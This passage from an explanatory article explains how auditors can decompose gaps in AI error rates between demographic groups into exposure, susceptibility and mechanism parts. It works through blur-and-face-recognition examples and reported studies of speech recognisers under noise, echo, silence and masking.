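Reversals were common, and more so with the more flexible models. Most were not statistically significant, even under a lenient test that required only one of the two conflicting estimates to differ clearly from zero. The subsets also overlap heavily, because 100 of them are random samples of the same patients. The counts are therefore better evidence that reversals happen in real data than of how often other researchers should expect them.

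In a subset of 816 patients with moderately raised heart rates, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. With women as the reference group, the men's characteristics at admission added 2.1 points to the gap, so a doctor might ask why men were arriving in a worse state. The same characteristics reduced the gap by 0.7 points when men were the reference group. Neither that reduction nor the 3.5-point gap was significantly different from zero.

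The problem persists in larger samples. When Quintero and colleagues repeated the exercise with census data on about 870,000 American workers, linear regression produced reversals in 35 of 217 income comparisons. They recommend always reporting results for both reference groups.

In an AI audit with a single corruption, the exposure part can change sign only if the corruption causes errors in one group and prevents them in the other. It would be strange for blur to do this, so the exposure part should usually keep its sign. The unexplained part can change sign more easily. Suppose group A has *p* = 10%, *a* = 4% and *d* = 30 points, while group B has *p* = 30%, *a* = 6% and *d* = 20 points. The error rates are 7% and 12%.

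| Reference group | Exposure | Clean error and susceptibility together | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Once the auditors account for blur, the system seems to work slightly better for B if A is the reference group and slightly worse for B if B is. The figures are exact, so sampling error does not explain the reversal. The system fails more often on B's sharp photographs (6% against 4%) and less often on B's blurred ones (26% against 34%), so the overall comparison depends on the share of photographs that are blurred. Reporting these four error rates would inform readers much better than reporting either row of the table.

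### Does averaging solve the problem?

An obvious response is to average the two figures, 4 and 8, which gives 6 points, or 55% of the gap in the first example. Kitagawa's two-part version already averages the two groups. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides credit by averaging over every possible order of events, gives the same result.

The first difficulty is that there are several ways to average. Rahimi and Hashemi Nazari list three from the literature on wages, named after Reimers, Cotton and Neumark. Applied to the blur example, they give the following results:

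- Reimers takes the simple average of the two groups' coefficients. The average susceptibility is 30 points, so exposure accounts for 6 points of the gap, or 55%.
- Cotton weights each group by its size. With 1,000 photographs per group the answer is again 6 points. If the auditors had tested 9,000 photographs of A and 1,000 of B, with all the rates unchanged, it would be 4.4 points, or 40%.
- Neumark fits one model to both groups together. With 1,000 photographs each, 159 of the 400 blurred photographs fail and 71 of the 1,600 sharp ones do. The pooled susceptibility is about 35 points, so exposure accounts for 7.1 points, or 64%.

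Cotton's version is particularly awkward for audits because the number of photographs from each group often depends only on what the auditors could collect. Herrera and colleagues used Neumark's version in their study of mental health, on the grounds that it suits cases with no clear basis for choosing either group. That convention is defensible, but other choices are possible.

The second difficulty is that averaging the two figures hides any disagreement between them. Quintero and colleagues note that a small positive average can come from two small positive figures or from two large figures with opposite signs. The average also may not match the effect of any actual change. In the blur example, giving B's photographs A's share of blur reduces the error gap by 8 points, not the average of 6. An average is a reasonable headline figure when the two directions give similar results and both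 are reported beside it.

### Differences and ratios

The formula measures susceptibility as a difference in error rates. Using a ratio instead can lead to a different conclusion, as it did for smoking and heart disease. Suppose corruption raises the error rate from 5% to 25% for group A and from 10% to 30% for group B. Both rates rise by 20 percentage points, but group A's is five times as high as before and group B's is three times as high.

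Corruption adds 20 points to the error rate in both groups, so *d* is equal and the groups don't differ in susceptibility. The gap between them is 5 points with or without corruption. But B's error rate is twice A's on clean inputs and only 1.2 times A's on corrupted ones, so corruption makes the groups more alike when they are compared by ratio. It also multiplies A's error rate by 5 and B's by only 3, which makes A look more susceptible.

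The result changes again if we take the ratio of accuracies instead of error rates. A's accuracy falls from 95% to 75%, which is 78.9% of its original value. B's falls from 90% to 70%, which is 77.8%. By this measure, B looks very slightly more susceptible. Subtraction gives the same result either way, because a 20-point rise in the error rate is always a 20-point fall in accuracy.

The same pattern holds for other numbers. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) explain in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the difference scale, the ratio scale, or both. In an audit, if corruption causes errors and the groups' error rates already differ on clean inputs, the groups cannot be equally susceptible on both scales. Anyone who reports that a corruption "affects both groups equally"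 therefore has to name the scale.

Subtraction is usually more useful for deciding what to fix. In the example, cleaning up 1,000 corrupted inputs would prevent 200 errors in either group, and a team comparing costs needs that number. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* makes the same point about allocating medical treatments and notes that guidelines suggest reporting both scales. Ratios are still worth reporting, partly because the published results of some tests, such as those of speech recognition, may include only ratios.

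### When a part describes a cause

So far the parts only divide the gap arithmetically, without showing what causes it. Saying that exposure causes 8 points of the gap means predicting that B's error rate would fall by 8 points if someone changed B's photographs to have the same share of blur as A's. Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, use such predictions to define the parts of a gap. They study differences in wages, imprisonment and health between Black and white men in the United States, and imagine an intervention that gives Black men the same distribution of school-age test scores as white men. The part due to test scores is the amount by which the gap would shrink, and the residual is what would remain.

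The imagined intervention changes test scores while leaving race fixed, which avoids a long dispute about whether race can be a cause and what it would mean to change it. Auditors can do the same by imagining a sharper photograph of the same person.

The prediction holds only if no unmeasured factor causes both the corruption and the errors. Dim light is an obvious suspect, because it makes cameras use longer exposures, which blur the picture, and it also hides facial features. Suppose 800 of a group's 1,000 photographs are in good light and 200 in dim light:

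| Light | Sharp photographs | Error rate when sharp | Blurred photographs | Error rate when blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 720 | 5% | 80 | 15% |
| Dim | 80 | 25% | 120 | 35% |
| All | 800 | 7% | 200 | 27% |

Blur adds 10 points to the error rate in either kind of light. But auditors who did not record the light would see error rates of 7% without blur and 27% with it, and conclude that *d* is 20 points. They would predict that halving the blur lowers the overall error rate by 2 points. A steadier camera that halved the blur but left the rooms as dim as before would lower it by only 1 point.

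The solution is to record the light and compare sharp and blurred photographs separately in good light and in dim light. Each group must have both sharp and blurred photographs in each kind of light. Jackson and VanderWeele similarly adjust for family circumstances in childhood, because poverty may lower both test scores and later wages. They call causal readings of the Oaxaca–Blinder method "highly questionable" when researchers have not dealt with such common causes. When researchers have adjusted for all the common causes, and none of these results from race or earlier targets, the method's explained part equals the reduction that the intervention would bring.

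Adjusting for childhood circumstances does not always change the result much. In Jackson and VanderWeele's data, equalising test scores would remove 66% of the wage gap with this adjustment and 69% without it. For health the figures were 85% and 112%, although the estimates were imprecise. The choice of intervention made a bigger difference, as equalising years of schooling instead of test scores would remove only 27% of the wage gap. "Equalising blur" could also refer to different interventions, such as prompting the user to retake the photograph or sharpening it afterwards with a program, and these could have quite different effects on errors.

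Auditors can never be certain that they have recorded every common cause, but they can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unrecorded one would have to be to overturn their conclusion. *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (2024) proposes such an analysis for a family of these methods.

Yu and Elwert identify a source of error gaps that the four-part formula leaves out. Two groups can have the same amount of blur and the same average harm from it, but different error rates, if blur in one group falls mainly on the people it harms most. Suppose half of each group wear glasses, blur adds 50 percentage points to the error rate for people with glasses and 10 for everyone else, and 20% of each group's photographs are blurred. In group A, blur is spread evenly and adds 6 points to the group's error rate. In group B, all the blurred photographs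 are of people with glasses, and blur adds 10 points.

Yu and Elwert call this extra 4 points the selection component, and say that earlier decompositions included only differences in exposure and in average effect. An auditor who had not recorded glasses would measure a *d* of 30 points for A and 50 for B and attribute the 4 points to susceptibility, which would suggest retraining the model on group B. But the model treats the two groups identically, and the gap would close if B's blur were spread as evenly as A's.

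## Estimating the parts from audit data

An audit that records only "blurred" or "sharp" loses information, because blur comes in degrees and a photograph can also be dark, tilted or small. *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* describes cutting a graded quantity into categories as an extreme form of measurement error. Finer categories help, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five levels of blur, five of lighting and three of resolution make 75 combinations, so 1,000 photographs per group would average about 13 per combination.

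Researchers have developed methods for this problem, mostly to explain why a model loses accuracy in a new population. An auditor can apply them by treating group A as the original population and group B as the new one.

### Comparing the groups on inputs they share

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare error rates only on inputs that both populations contain. Suppose auditors record three levels of blur in 1,000 photographs per group:

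| Blur | A's photographs | A's error rate | B's photographs | B's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 5% | 300 | 5% |
| Mild | 400 | 15% | 400 | 20% |
| Heavy | 0 | unknown | 300 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 9% | 1,000 | 23% |

The gap is 14 points. The four-part formula breaks down here because nobody knows how often the system would fail on heavily blurred photographs of group A. The auditors can still compare the groups on a shared mix of photographs, in which each level of blur has a share proportional to:

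(A's share × B's share) ÷ (A's share + B's share)

This gives 0.2 for sharp photographs, 0.2 for mildly blurred ones and 0 for heavily blurred ones, so the shared mix is half sharp and half mildly blurred. On that mix, the system's error rate is 10% for group A and 12.5% for group B. The gap then divides into three terms:

| What changes | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A's own photographs to the shared mix, at A's error rates | 10 − 9 | 1 |
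| A's error rates to B's, on the shared mix | 12.5 − 10 | 2.5 |
| The shared mix to B's own photographs, at B's error rates | 23 − 12.5 | 10.5 |

The 2.5 points in the middle row are mechanism heterogeneity, and the other 11.5 come from differences in the photographs. Cai and colleagues say that the split between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary, so it is usually safe to add them together. The auditors could also have chosen a different formula for the shared mix. If they had used the smaller of the two groups' shares at each level, the middle row would be 2.9 points. In their experiments, Cai and colleagues found that such choices made little difference to the conclusions.

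With many characteristics there is no small table to read from, and estimating an error rate for every possible input would take far too much data. Cai and colleagues avoid this by weighting the inputs that the auditors already have:

1. Calculate each group's ordinary error rate.
2. Pool the inputs and train a second classifier to estimate, from the recorded characteristics, the probability that an input came from group B.
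3. Weight each of A's inputs by that probability, and each of B's by the probability that it came from group A. If the groups differ in size, adjust for this.
4. Calculate each group's error rate again with the weights.
5. Subtract each of the four error rates from the next, as in the table.

In the example, a third of all sharp photographs come from group B, so each of A's 600 gets a weight of one-third and each of B's 300 gets a weight of two-thirds, for a weighted total of 200 in each group. Mildly blurred photographs each get a weight of one-half, which also gives 200 per group, and B's heavily blurred photographs get a weight of zero.

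In step 2, auditors of face recognition should give the classifier only the recorded defects, such as blur and brightness. A classifier given the whole photograph could probably tell the groups apart by their faces, and the groups would then seem to have almost nothing in common.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts from US census data whether a person has a job. They trained it on West Virginia, where it was 70% accurate, and applied it to Maryland, where it was 61% accurate. The two input terms were 0.8 and 1.4 points, and the change in error rates on the shared mix was 6.3 points, with standard errors of roughly 1 point or less. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left education out of the data, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated. An analyst who saw only these results would conclude that similar people have different job prospects in the two states.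 Once the model could use education as an input, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, so most of the apparent difference in mechanism was a difference in an unrecorded characteristic. In an audit that recorded only blur, a difference in dim lighting would likewise look like a difference in mechanism.

The result also depends on how the auditors describe the inputs. Cai and colleagues compared two satellite image classifiers, using each classifier's own internal features to describe the images. Both classifiers did about 7 points worse on newer images. For the one trained in the standard way, the input terms accounted for essentially the whole drop. For the other, which had been trained to give old and new images similar features, the mechanism term accounted for 5.3 of the 7 points.

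### When the groups share few inputs

Overlap means that both groups contain cases with the same input characteristics. In the blur example, it fails for heavily blurred photographs, so the 10.5 points in the last row need careful interpretation. The method counts them as a difference in inputs. But if heavy blur would cause errors on only 25% of A's photographs, against 45% of B's, some of those points would reflect B's greater susceptibility, and the audit has no data that could show this.

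Cai and colleagues trained an employment model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. Accuracy fell by about 17.4 points, with 17.2 points attributed to the last term. When they included older people but under-represented them, accuracy fell by about 7.5 points, with 5.2 attributed to the last term and 2.0 to the other input term. The first model needed new data from older people, while reweighting the existing data was enough to raise the second model's accuracy from 69% to 80%.

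Other methods weight A's photographs to resemble B's directly, without a shared mix, and their estimates can be unreliable when the two groups overlap little. Suppose one of A's 1,000 photographs is heavily blurred, compared with 300 of B's. That one photograph then stands in for 300. If the system gets it wrong, the estimate of A's error rate on B-like photographs is 30 percentage points higher than if the system gets it right. *Transporting treatment effects by calibrating large-scale observational outcomes* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulations of medical trials. When two populations differed strongly in a single characteristic, some weighting estimators had infinite variance, and their confidence intervals became unreliable well before the difference was that large.

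The weights for a shared mix stay between 0 and 1 before rescaling, so no photograph can dominate in this way. But the mechanism term describes fewer photographs as the groups' inputs overlap less. If the groups share no inputs at all, the division is invalid. Auditors should therefore report how much of each group the shared mix represents. In the example, the shared mix covers both levels of blur found in A's photographs but only two of the three found in B's.

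### Dividing the parts among several defects

Auditors who find that inputs explain most of a gap may want to know which defect to fix. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) first divides a drop in accuracy into a part due to inputs and a part due to the relationship between inputs and outcomes, then divides each part among the individual variables. It treats background variables such as age and sex separately.

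Their measure for each variable starts from how much accuracy changes for each type of person when all the other inputs shift to the new population's pattern. The researchers then shift only some of those inputs and calculate how much of the variation in accuracy change between types of people this reproduces. Suppose that shifting blur alone reproduces 50% of the variation, shifting lighting alone reproduces 30%, and shifting both reproduces all of it. Blur adds 50% if it is shifted first and 70% if it is shifted second. The Shapley value averages these, so blur gets 60%, and the same calculation gives lighting 40%.

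These are shares of variation, so they cannot be converted into points of the gap, for example to say that blur accounts for 5 of 8 points. Feng and colleagues chose this measure because the change in average accuracy can point to the wrong variable. In their simulation, only one variable shifted, but a second depended on it. Their method correctly gave more importance to the first variable, while the alternatives they tried gave more to the second.

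They also studied a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It was 70% accurate on general patients but only 53% accurate on patients with heart failure, a comparison much like one between subgroups in an audit. Differences in the inputs explained most of the drop. Comparing averages did little to show why, because nearly every variable differed between the two sets of patients. The detailed division identified two of the 16 diagnosis codes, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. This made sense to the hospital's clinicians, because more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. Even with 3,750 patients in each set, the researchers could not tell which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

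The size of a difference between populations is a poor guide to its effect on errors. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) trains one classifier to distinguish two populations by their inputs and another to distinguish them by inputs and outcomes together. Comparing the classifiers shows how much the relationship between inputs and outcomes differs between the populations. This can be a useful warning, but a large difference may cause few errors if it involves something the model hardly uses.

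### Why an itemised list can mislead

Dividing the mechanism part among variables is harder. Analysts can compare the two groups' coefficients one by one in a simple linear regression, but with a flexible model they first have to break each group's model into pieces, such as a constant, a piece for blur and a piece for lighting. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) show in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* that two popular ways of doing this can make a difference in inputs look like a difference in mechanism.

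Suppose the error rate in both groups is 5% on a photograph with no blur and rises by 1 percentage point per unit of blur. Group A's photographs average 10 units of blur and group B's average 30. Functional ANOVA, one of the two methods, centres each piece on the group's own average. It would therefore give A's error rate as 15% plus 1 point for each unit of blur above 10, and B's as 35% plus 1 point for each unit above 30. These formulas describe the same line, but an auditor who compares their pieces on A's photographs will find that B's constant is 20 points higher and B's blur piece is 20 points lower. The auditor could wrongly conclude that the system has a large general problem with group B but handles B's blur very well.

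The two mistakes cancel, so the total for mechanism is correctly zero, but its breakdown is wrong. Quintero and colleagues prove that functional ANOVA is guaranteed to avoid such mistakes for every model only if the two groups' inputs have the same distribution, in which case there is no difference in inputs to explain.

In the blur example, analysts can solve this by describing both groups relative to the same fixed point, such as a perfectly sharp photograph. More generally, they can use the same reference distribution for both groups. But that distribution may include inputs that neither group has, such as a very dark photograph with extreme blur, and flexible models can make arbitrary predictions on inputs unlike their training data. Quintero and colleagues do not resolve this trade-off.

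*Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (Koh, November 2026) avoids the difficulty by itemising only the input part. It treats the division as a game with two teams. One team has a single player, which replaces group B's model with group A's. Each player on the other team switches one input. The method first divides the gap between the teams by averaging over which team goes first, which is the same as averaging the results for the two reference groups. It then divides the input team's total among its players using the Owen value, an extension of the Shapley value, so that the items always add up to the total.

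Switching one input at a time creates hybrids, such as a photograph with A's blur and B's lighting, and the data do not show which photographs to combine. Koh pairs photographs from the two groups to make the paired photographs as similar as possible overall. If both groups have the same set of photographs, each one is paired with its own copy and switching changes nothing.

Koh applied the method to body mass index among 730 men in the UK and 1,864 in the US, using 53 types of gut bacteria as the inputs. The UK average was 0.53 lower. Differences in the bacteria accounted for 19% of the gap, and differences in how the bacteria related to body mass accounted for the other 81%. Koh points out that the 81% also includes the effects of diet, age, exercise and anything else missing from the data. The method could be applied to AI errors by scoring each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0,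 but Koh has not tested this. The method does not yet provide confidence intervals.

### Finding the people who lose most

All of these methods explain an average, which may combine a severe problem for some people with no problem for others. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, test for severe problems within subgroups. Users choose the smallest subgroup they care about and the largest loss of accuracy they would tolerate. The test checks whether any subgroup of at least that size has a larger loss, either because of its inputs or because of how inputs relate to outcomes.

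Measuring the worst subgroup on the same data used to find it would exaggerate the problem, since some subgroups look bad by chance. Singh and colleagues therefore use one part of the data to find a candidate subgroup and the rest to test it. If the test shows a large enough loss, they run a second round of tests to look for variables that could explain it.

Singh and colleagues applied this to another model, which predicts returns to hospital. It was developed at an academic hospital and moved to one that mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. The number of emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both kinds of change. Singh and colleagues found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the discrepancy,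 differences in inputs no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup.

The second round of tests is easy to misread because it keeps a variable as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out. A small audit can rule out very little, so it may leave a long list of possible explanations. Singh and colleagues leave it to experts to decide which of them is the real cause.

### What a faulty record of corruption does

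The problem with the emergency visits was in the record of an input, and audits could have the same problem. Auditors with thousands of photographs will probably use software to detect blur, and the software will make mistakes.

In the exposure audit from the beginning, the system errs on 5% of sharp photographs and 45% of blurred ones in both groups. Blur affects 10% of A's photographs and 30% of B's, and this difference in exposure explains the whole 8-point gap. If the auditors used a blur detector with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity in both groups, it would flag 70% of blurred photographs and mistakenly flag 5% of sharp ones.

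| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged: blurred | 70 | 210 |
| Flagged: sharp | 45 | 35 |
| Not flagged: blurred | 30 | 90 |
| Not flagged: sharp | 855 | 665 |
| Share of flagged photographs that are blurred | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Share of unflagged photographs that are blurred | 3.4% | 11.9% |

The detector is equally good for both groups, but its flags are less reliable for group A. The share of flagged photographs that are really blurred, called the detector's positive predictive value, depends on how common blur is. Group A has many sharp photographs that the detector can flag by mistake and few blurred ones, so 39% of A's flags are false, compared with 14% of B's. Unflagged photographs are more often wrong for B, because B has more blurred photographs for the detector to miss.

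Each photograph has a 5% chance of error, plus 40 points if it is blurred. The error rates that the auditors see are therefore:

- flagged photographs: 5 + 40 × 60.9% = 29% for A, and 5 + 40 × 85.7% = 39% for B;
- unflagged photographs: 5 + 40 × 3.4% = 6.4% for A, and 5 + 40 × 11.9% = 9.8% for B.

The system now seems to do worse on group B whether or not a photograph is "blurred". The difference in exposure also shrinks, because the detector flags 11.5% of A's photographs and 24.5% of B's, a difference of 13 points when the true one is 20. Susceptibility appears to be 23.0 points for A and 29.5 for B. Putting these figures into the four-part formula gives:

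| Part | True value | Value with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0 | 3.4 |
| Susceptibility | 0 | 0.8 |
| Exposure | 8 | 3.0 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0.8 |

Exposure explains 3.0 of the 8 points (37%) with A as the reference group and 3.8 (48%) with B. The auditors would probably recommend retraining the model on group B, although the model treats both groups identically and more photographs would not help.

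Epidemiologists have the same problem when they adjust for a misclassified confounder. *Quantitative Bias Analysis for a Misclassified Confounder* studies a yes-or-no confounder recorded with the same sensitivity and specificity for everyone, as blur is by the detector. Methods for correcting tables for misclassification go back at least to 1977, according to *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*.

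One correction, the subject of *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, recovers a true share from an observed one:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For group A this gives (11.5% − 5%) ÷ 0.65 = 10%, and for group B (24.5% − 5%) ÷ 0.65 = 30%. The auditors can then apply the same correction to the system's errors alone. On average the detector flags 37.5% of A's 90 errors, so the true share on blurred photographs is (37.5% − 5%) ÷ 0.65 = 50%. This is 45 errors on 100 blurred photographs, the correct rate of 45%. The same calculation for group B gives 135 errors on 300 blurred photographs, also 45%, so the false difference in mechanism disappears.

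This works only if the auditors know how accurate the detector is. They can estimate its accuracy by checking some photographs by hand, separately for each group if the accuracy might differ between groups. But a sample of 200 photographs from B would include only about 60 blurred ones, so an estimated sensitivity of 70% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Dividing by 0.65 also multiplies any sampling error in the flagged share by about 1.5.

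The second step also requires the detector to be equally accurate on photographs the system gets right and those it gets wrong. This may well be false for blur, since heavy blur is probably both easier to detect and more likely to cause an error. Recording the amount of blur, or checking a sample that includes enough of the system's errors, would be safer than relying on a single pair of figures.

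### How many inputs an audit needs

Even with perfect records, the parts of a gap can be much less certain than the gap itself. In the exposure audit, with 1,000 photographs per group, the 95% margins of error are roughly:

| Quantity | Estimate (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 8 | ±2.9 |
| Exposure part, with A as the reference group | 8 | ±2.4 |
| Difference in susceptibility, *d* | 0 | ±11.5 |

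The auditors can be confident that there is a gap and that exposure accounts for most of it. They cannot rule out that blur adds 10 points more to B's error rate than to A's. The main reason is that only 100 of A's photographs are blurred. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many photographs.

Testing 500 blurred and 500 sharp photographs from each group would reduce the margin for the difference in *d* from 11.5 points to 6.7 without increasing the total number of photographs tested. The auditors would then need a separate random sample to estimate *p*, because they would have fixed the share of blurred photographs themselves.

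For more complicated methods, auditors can use a bootstrap. They draw a random sample of photographs of the original size from their own data, with replacement, and run the whole calculation on it. They repeat this several hundred times, and the spread of the results shows the uncertainty. Cai and colleagues recommend this for their method, although they proved only that a variant using half the data each time is valid. The two versions gave similar standard errors in their tests.

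Very small groups are a problem here too, because some of the new samples may contain no blurred photographs. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, handles a similar problem by drawing positive and negative cases separately when a metric needs both. It also lets users exclude groups below a minimum size.

The size of a group can mislead, because some measures use only part of it. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* reports an accuracy of 0.81 ± 0.03 and a sensitivity of 0.47 ± 0.08 for 711 chest X-rays of morbidly obese patients. The margin for sensitivity is wider because sensitivity depends only on the minority of patients who had an enlarged heart. To divide a gap in sensitivity into its parts, auditors would have to split that minority's X-rays again into clean and corrupted images.

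Testing many subgroups adds false alarms. If a system treats 20 subgroups equally and auditors test each at the usual 5% level, they should expect about one to look significantly different by chance. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This makes false alarms rarer but real differences harder to find. Singh and colleagues propose a single test for whether any subgroup is badly affected, but it can still miss a real problem. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each population, it detected a harmful change in inputs 94% of the time but a harmful change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes only 56% of the time.

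## Tests that give every group the same corruption

Auditors can add the corruption themselves. They run the system on clean inputs from each group, damage every input by the same known amount, and run the system again. The corrupted share, *p*, is 0% for both groups in the first run and 100% for both in the second. A group's susceptibility, *d*, is the rise in its error rate between the two runs, and any difference between groups in that rise is mechanism heterogeneity. This method avoids much of the difficulty of using existing photographs or recordings, where auditors have to measure the blur or noise and can't be sure that its apparent effect isn't due to something else, such as dim light.

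If auditors applied the same corruption to the sharp photographs from the two invented audits, the error rate would rise equally for both groups in the exposure audit and three times as much for group B as for group A in the susceptibility audit. Each photograph is compared with a corrupted copy of itself, so the person, pose and lighting stay the same. The test is also more precise than one that relies on photographs that happened to be blurred. With 1,000 sharp photographs per group, the margin of error for the difference in *d* in the exposure audit would be just under 5 points instead of 11.5.

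Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind for speech recognition, *Speech Robust Bench*, with 114 ways of making speech harder to transcribe. They measure harm by the word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The difference *d* is the WER on damaged speech minus the WER on clean speech. They found noticeable differences in robustness between English and Spanish speech and between male and female speakers.

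### Nine speech recognisers and twelve kinds of damage

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech recognisers on about 43,000 recordings. The aim was to find out whether recognisers that rely on a large language model treat speakers less equally, especially when the speech is hard to make out. Wav2Vec2 turns sound into letters without any model of language. Three sizes of OpenAI's Whisper learned from transcribed speech which words tend to follow which. The other five (two versions of Qwen3-ASR, two of Granite-Speech, and Canary-Qwen) pass the sound to a large language model already trained on text.

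About 16,400 recordings came from Common Voice, where volunteers read sentences aloud and report their accent. The rest came from Fair-Speech, a Meta dataset of US speakers who report their ethnicity. Ginjala and colleagues damaged both sets in four ways, at three levels each:

- background noise, with the speech 100 times, 10 times or exactly as powerful as the noise (20, 10 and 0 decibels);
- echo that takes 0.3, 0.6 or 1 second to fade;
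- silence inserted at a random point, lasting 25%, 50% or 75% as long as the recording;
- masking, which blanks out 10%, 20% or 30% of the sound in several chunks.

They measure inequality by dividing the highest group's WER by the lowest group's, leaving out groups with fewer than 50 recordings. The amplification ratio, α, shows how damage changes this figure:

α = (highest ÷ lowest WER on damaged speech) ÷ (highest ÷ lowest WER on clean speech)

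The ratio between groups grew if α is above 1 and shrank if α is below 1. A comparison in points can give a different answer, as with smoking and heart disease.

### Why heavy masking seems to make recognisers fairer

Masking 30% of the audio reduced the error ratio between ethnic groups for all nine recognisers, with α between 0.36 and 0.79. Ginjala and colleagues do not regard this as an improvement. They call a similar result on clean speech "low-accuracy parity", because the groups have similar error rates only when the recogniser performs badly for all of them.

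Much of the shrinkage occurs because adding the same amount to two unequal error rates brings their ratio closer to 1. On clean speech, the smallest Whisper model had a WER of 18.6% for Black speakers and 4.6% for Asian speakers, a ratio of 4.04. Masking raised its overall WER by 46.3 points, from 11.5% to 57.8%. If masking had added 46.3 points for every group, those two rates would have become 64.9% and 50.9%, the ratio would have dropped to 1.28, and α would have been 0.32. For this model, equal susceptibility would therefore produce an α of roughly 0.32, and no recogniser had an α that low.

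Masking widened this model's gap in percentage points. An α of at least 0.36 means that the highest group's WER was still at least 1.45 times the lowest group's. The overall WER of 57.8% lies between the two, so the narrowest possible gap is 57.8% against 39.7%, or 18 points, compared with 14 on clean speech. Masking therefore added at least 4 points to the gap, although the ratio alone would suggest that it reduced the inequality.

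This reversal may not hold for every recogniser. For the larger Qwen3-1.7B, the same calculation gives a gap of at least 2.8 points under masking, compared with 5.7 on clean speech, so its gap may have narrowed on both measures.

### Noise and the fairest recogniser

Qwen3-1.7B had the smallest ratio between accents on clean speech, at 1.82. With noise at 10 decibels the ratio rose to 2.96, giving an α of 1.63. The rates for each accent allow a comparison in points:

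| Accent | Recordings | WER, clean | WER, noisy | *d* (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 51 | 8.0% | 11.5% | 3.5 |
| Indian | 511 | 7.8% | 11.3% | 3.5 |
| US | 1,193 | 5.8% | 7.4% | 1.6 |
| English (England) | 381 | 6.7% | 8.0% | 1.3 |
| Australian | 98 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 0.0 |
| Canadian | 99 | 4.6% | 3.9% | −0.7 |

Here the two measures agree. The gap between the highest and lowest rates grew from 3.6 to 7.6 points, mainly because noise added errors for African and Indian accents but none for Australian and Canadian ones.

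Some of the change in the ratio is probably due to chance. The Canadian recordings contain about 1,000 words, so a fall of 0.7 points is about seven words. If the Canadian rate had stayed at 4.6%, α would have been 1.44. The comparison between Indian and US accents uses far more recordings, and that gap also grew, from 2.0 points to 3.9.

The experiment doesn't show why noise affected these accents more. Ginjala and colleagues' general explanation is that when audio is unclear, a recogniser has to rely on its language model, which was trained mostly on standard English. Another possibility is that the recogniser was already less confident about Indian-accented words in clean speech, so the same noise turned more of them into errors. This would resemble the face-matching example in which one group's scores started closer to the threshold. A team could check this by looking at the recogniser's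 confidence in each word on clean recordings.

### Silence and invented words

The largest α in the study, 4.64, came from the smallest Whisper model with silence equal to 25% of the recording's length. The WER for African accents rose from 20.3% to about 85%, while the WER for Canadian accents stayed near 6%, so the ratio between them rose from 3.23 to 15.0 and the gap grew from 14 percentage points to almost 80.

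Whisper sometimes produces words when nobody is speaking, and it can get stuck repeating a phrase. Under silence, such repetition made up 57–60% of the words Whisper wrongly added, compared with under 4% for Qwen3. Every added word counts as an error, so word error rate (WER) can go above 100%.

However, the 4.64 depends on 51 recordings containing about 520 words in total. A rise of 65 points is about 340 extra errors. The researchers let Whisper write up to 440 tokens (words or parts of words) per recording, so a single transcript stuck in a loop could have produced nearly all of those errors. When the silence was longer, α fell back to about 1.1. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that a short silence may trigger loops for particular accents, but one recording that happened to loop would produce the same pattern. The number of recordings that looped would be more informative than the average.

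The largest Whisper model shows similar instability. With the longest silence, its WER rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for accents from England but fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian accents. Ginjala and colleagues think the silence interrupted loops that Indian-accented speech had been triggering. That is plausible, but the 95% confidence interval for the Indian-accent rate on clean speech runs from 9.5% to 43.5%, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

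Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the researchers calculated them as if every recording were independent. Fair-Speech has only 593 speakers, with about 45 recordings each, and recordings of the same person are not independent, as Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They recommend averaging by speaker first, and estimate that detecting a 10-point gap typically takes about 35 speakers per group.

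### Degraded faces and the match threshold

Two studies applied the same design to computer-generated faces, which researchers can produce in any number and corrupt in any way. Their false-match results appear to conflict.

In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, the researchers generated 50,000 faces. In each of 256 rounds, they filled a database with 167 faces, in roughly the racial mix of the US population, and searched it for 167 degraded faces, about half of which belonged to people in the database. They varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, head angle, and resolution one at a time, and kept the similarity score needed for a match the same throughout.

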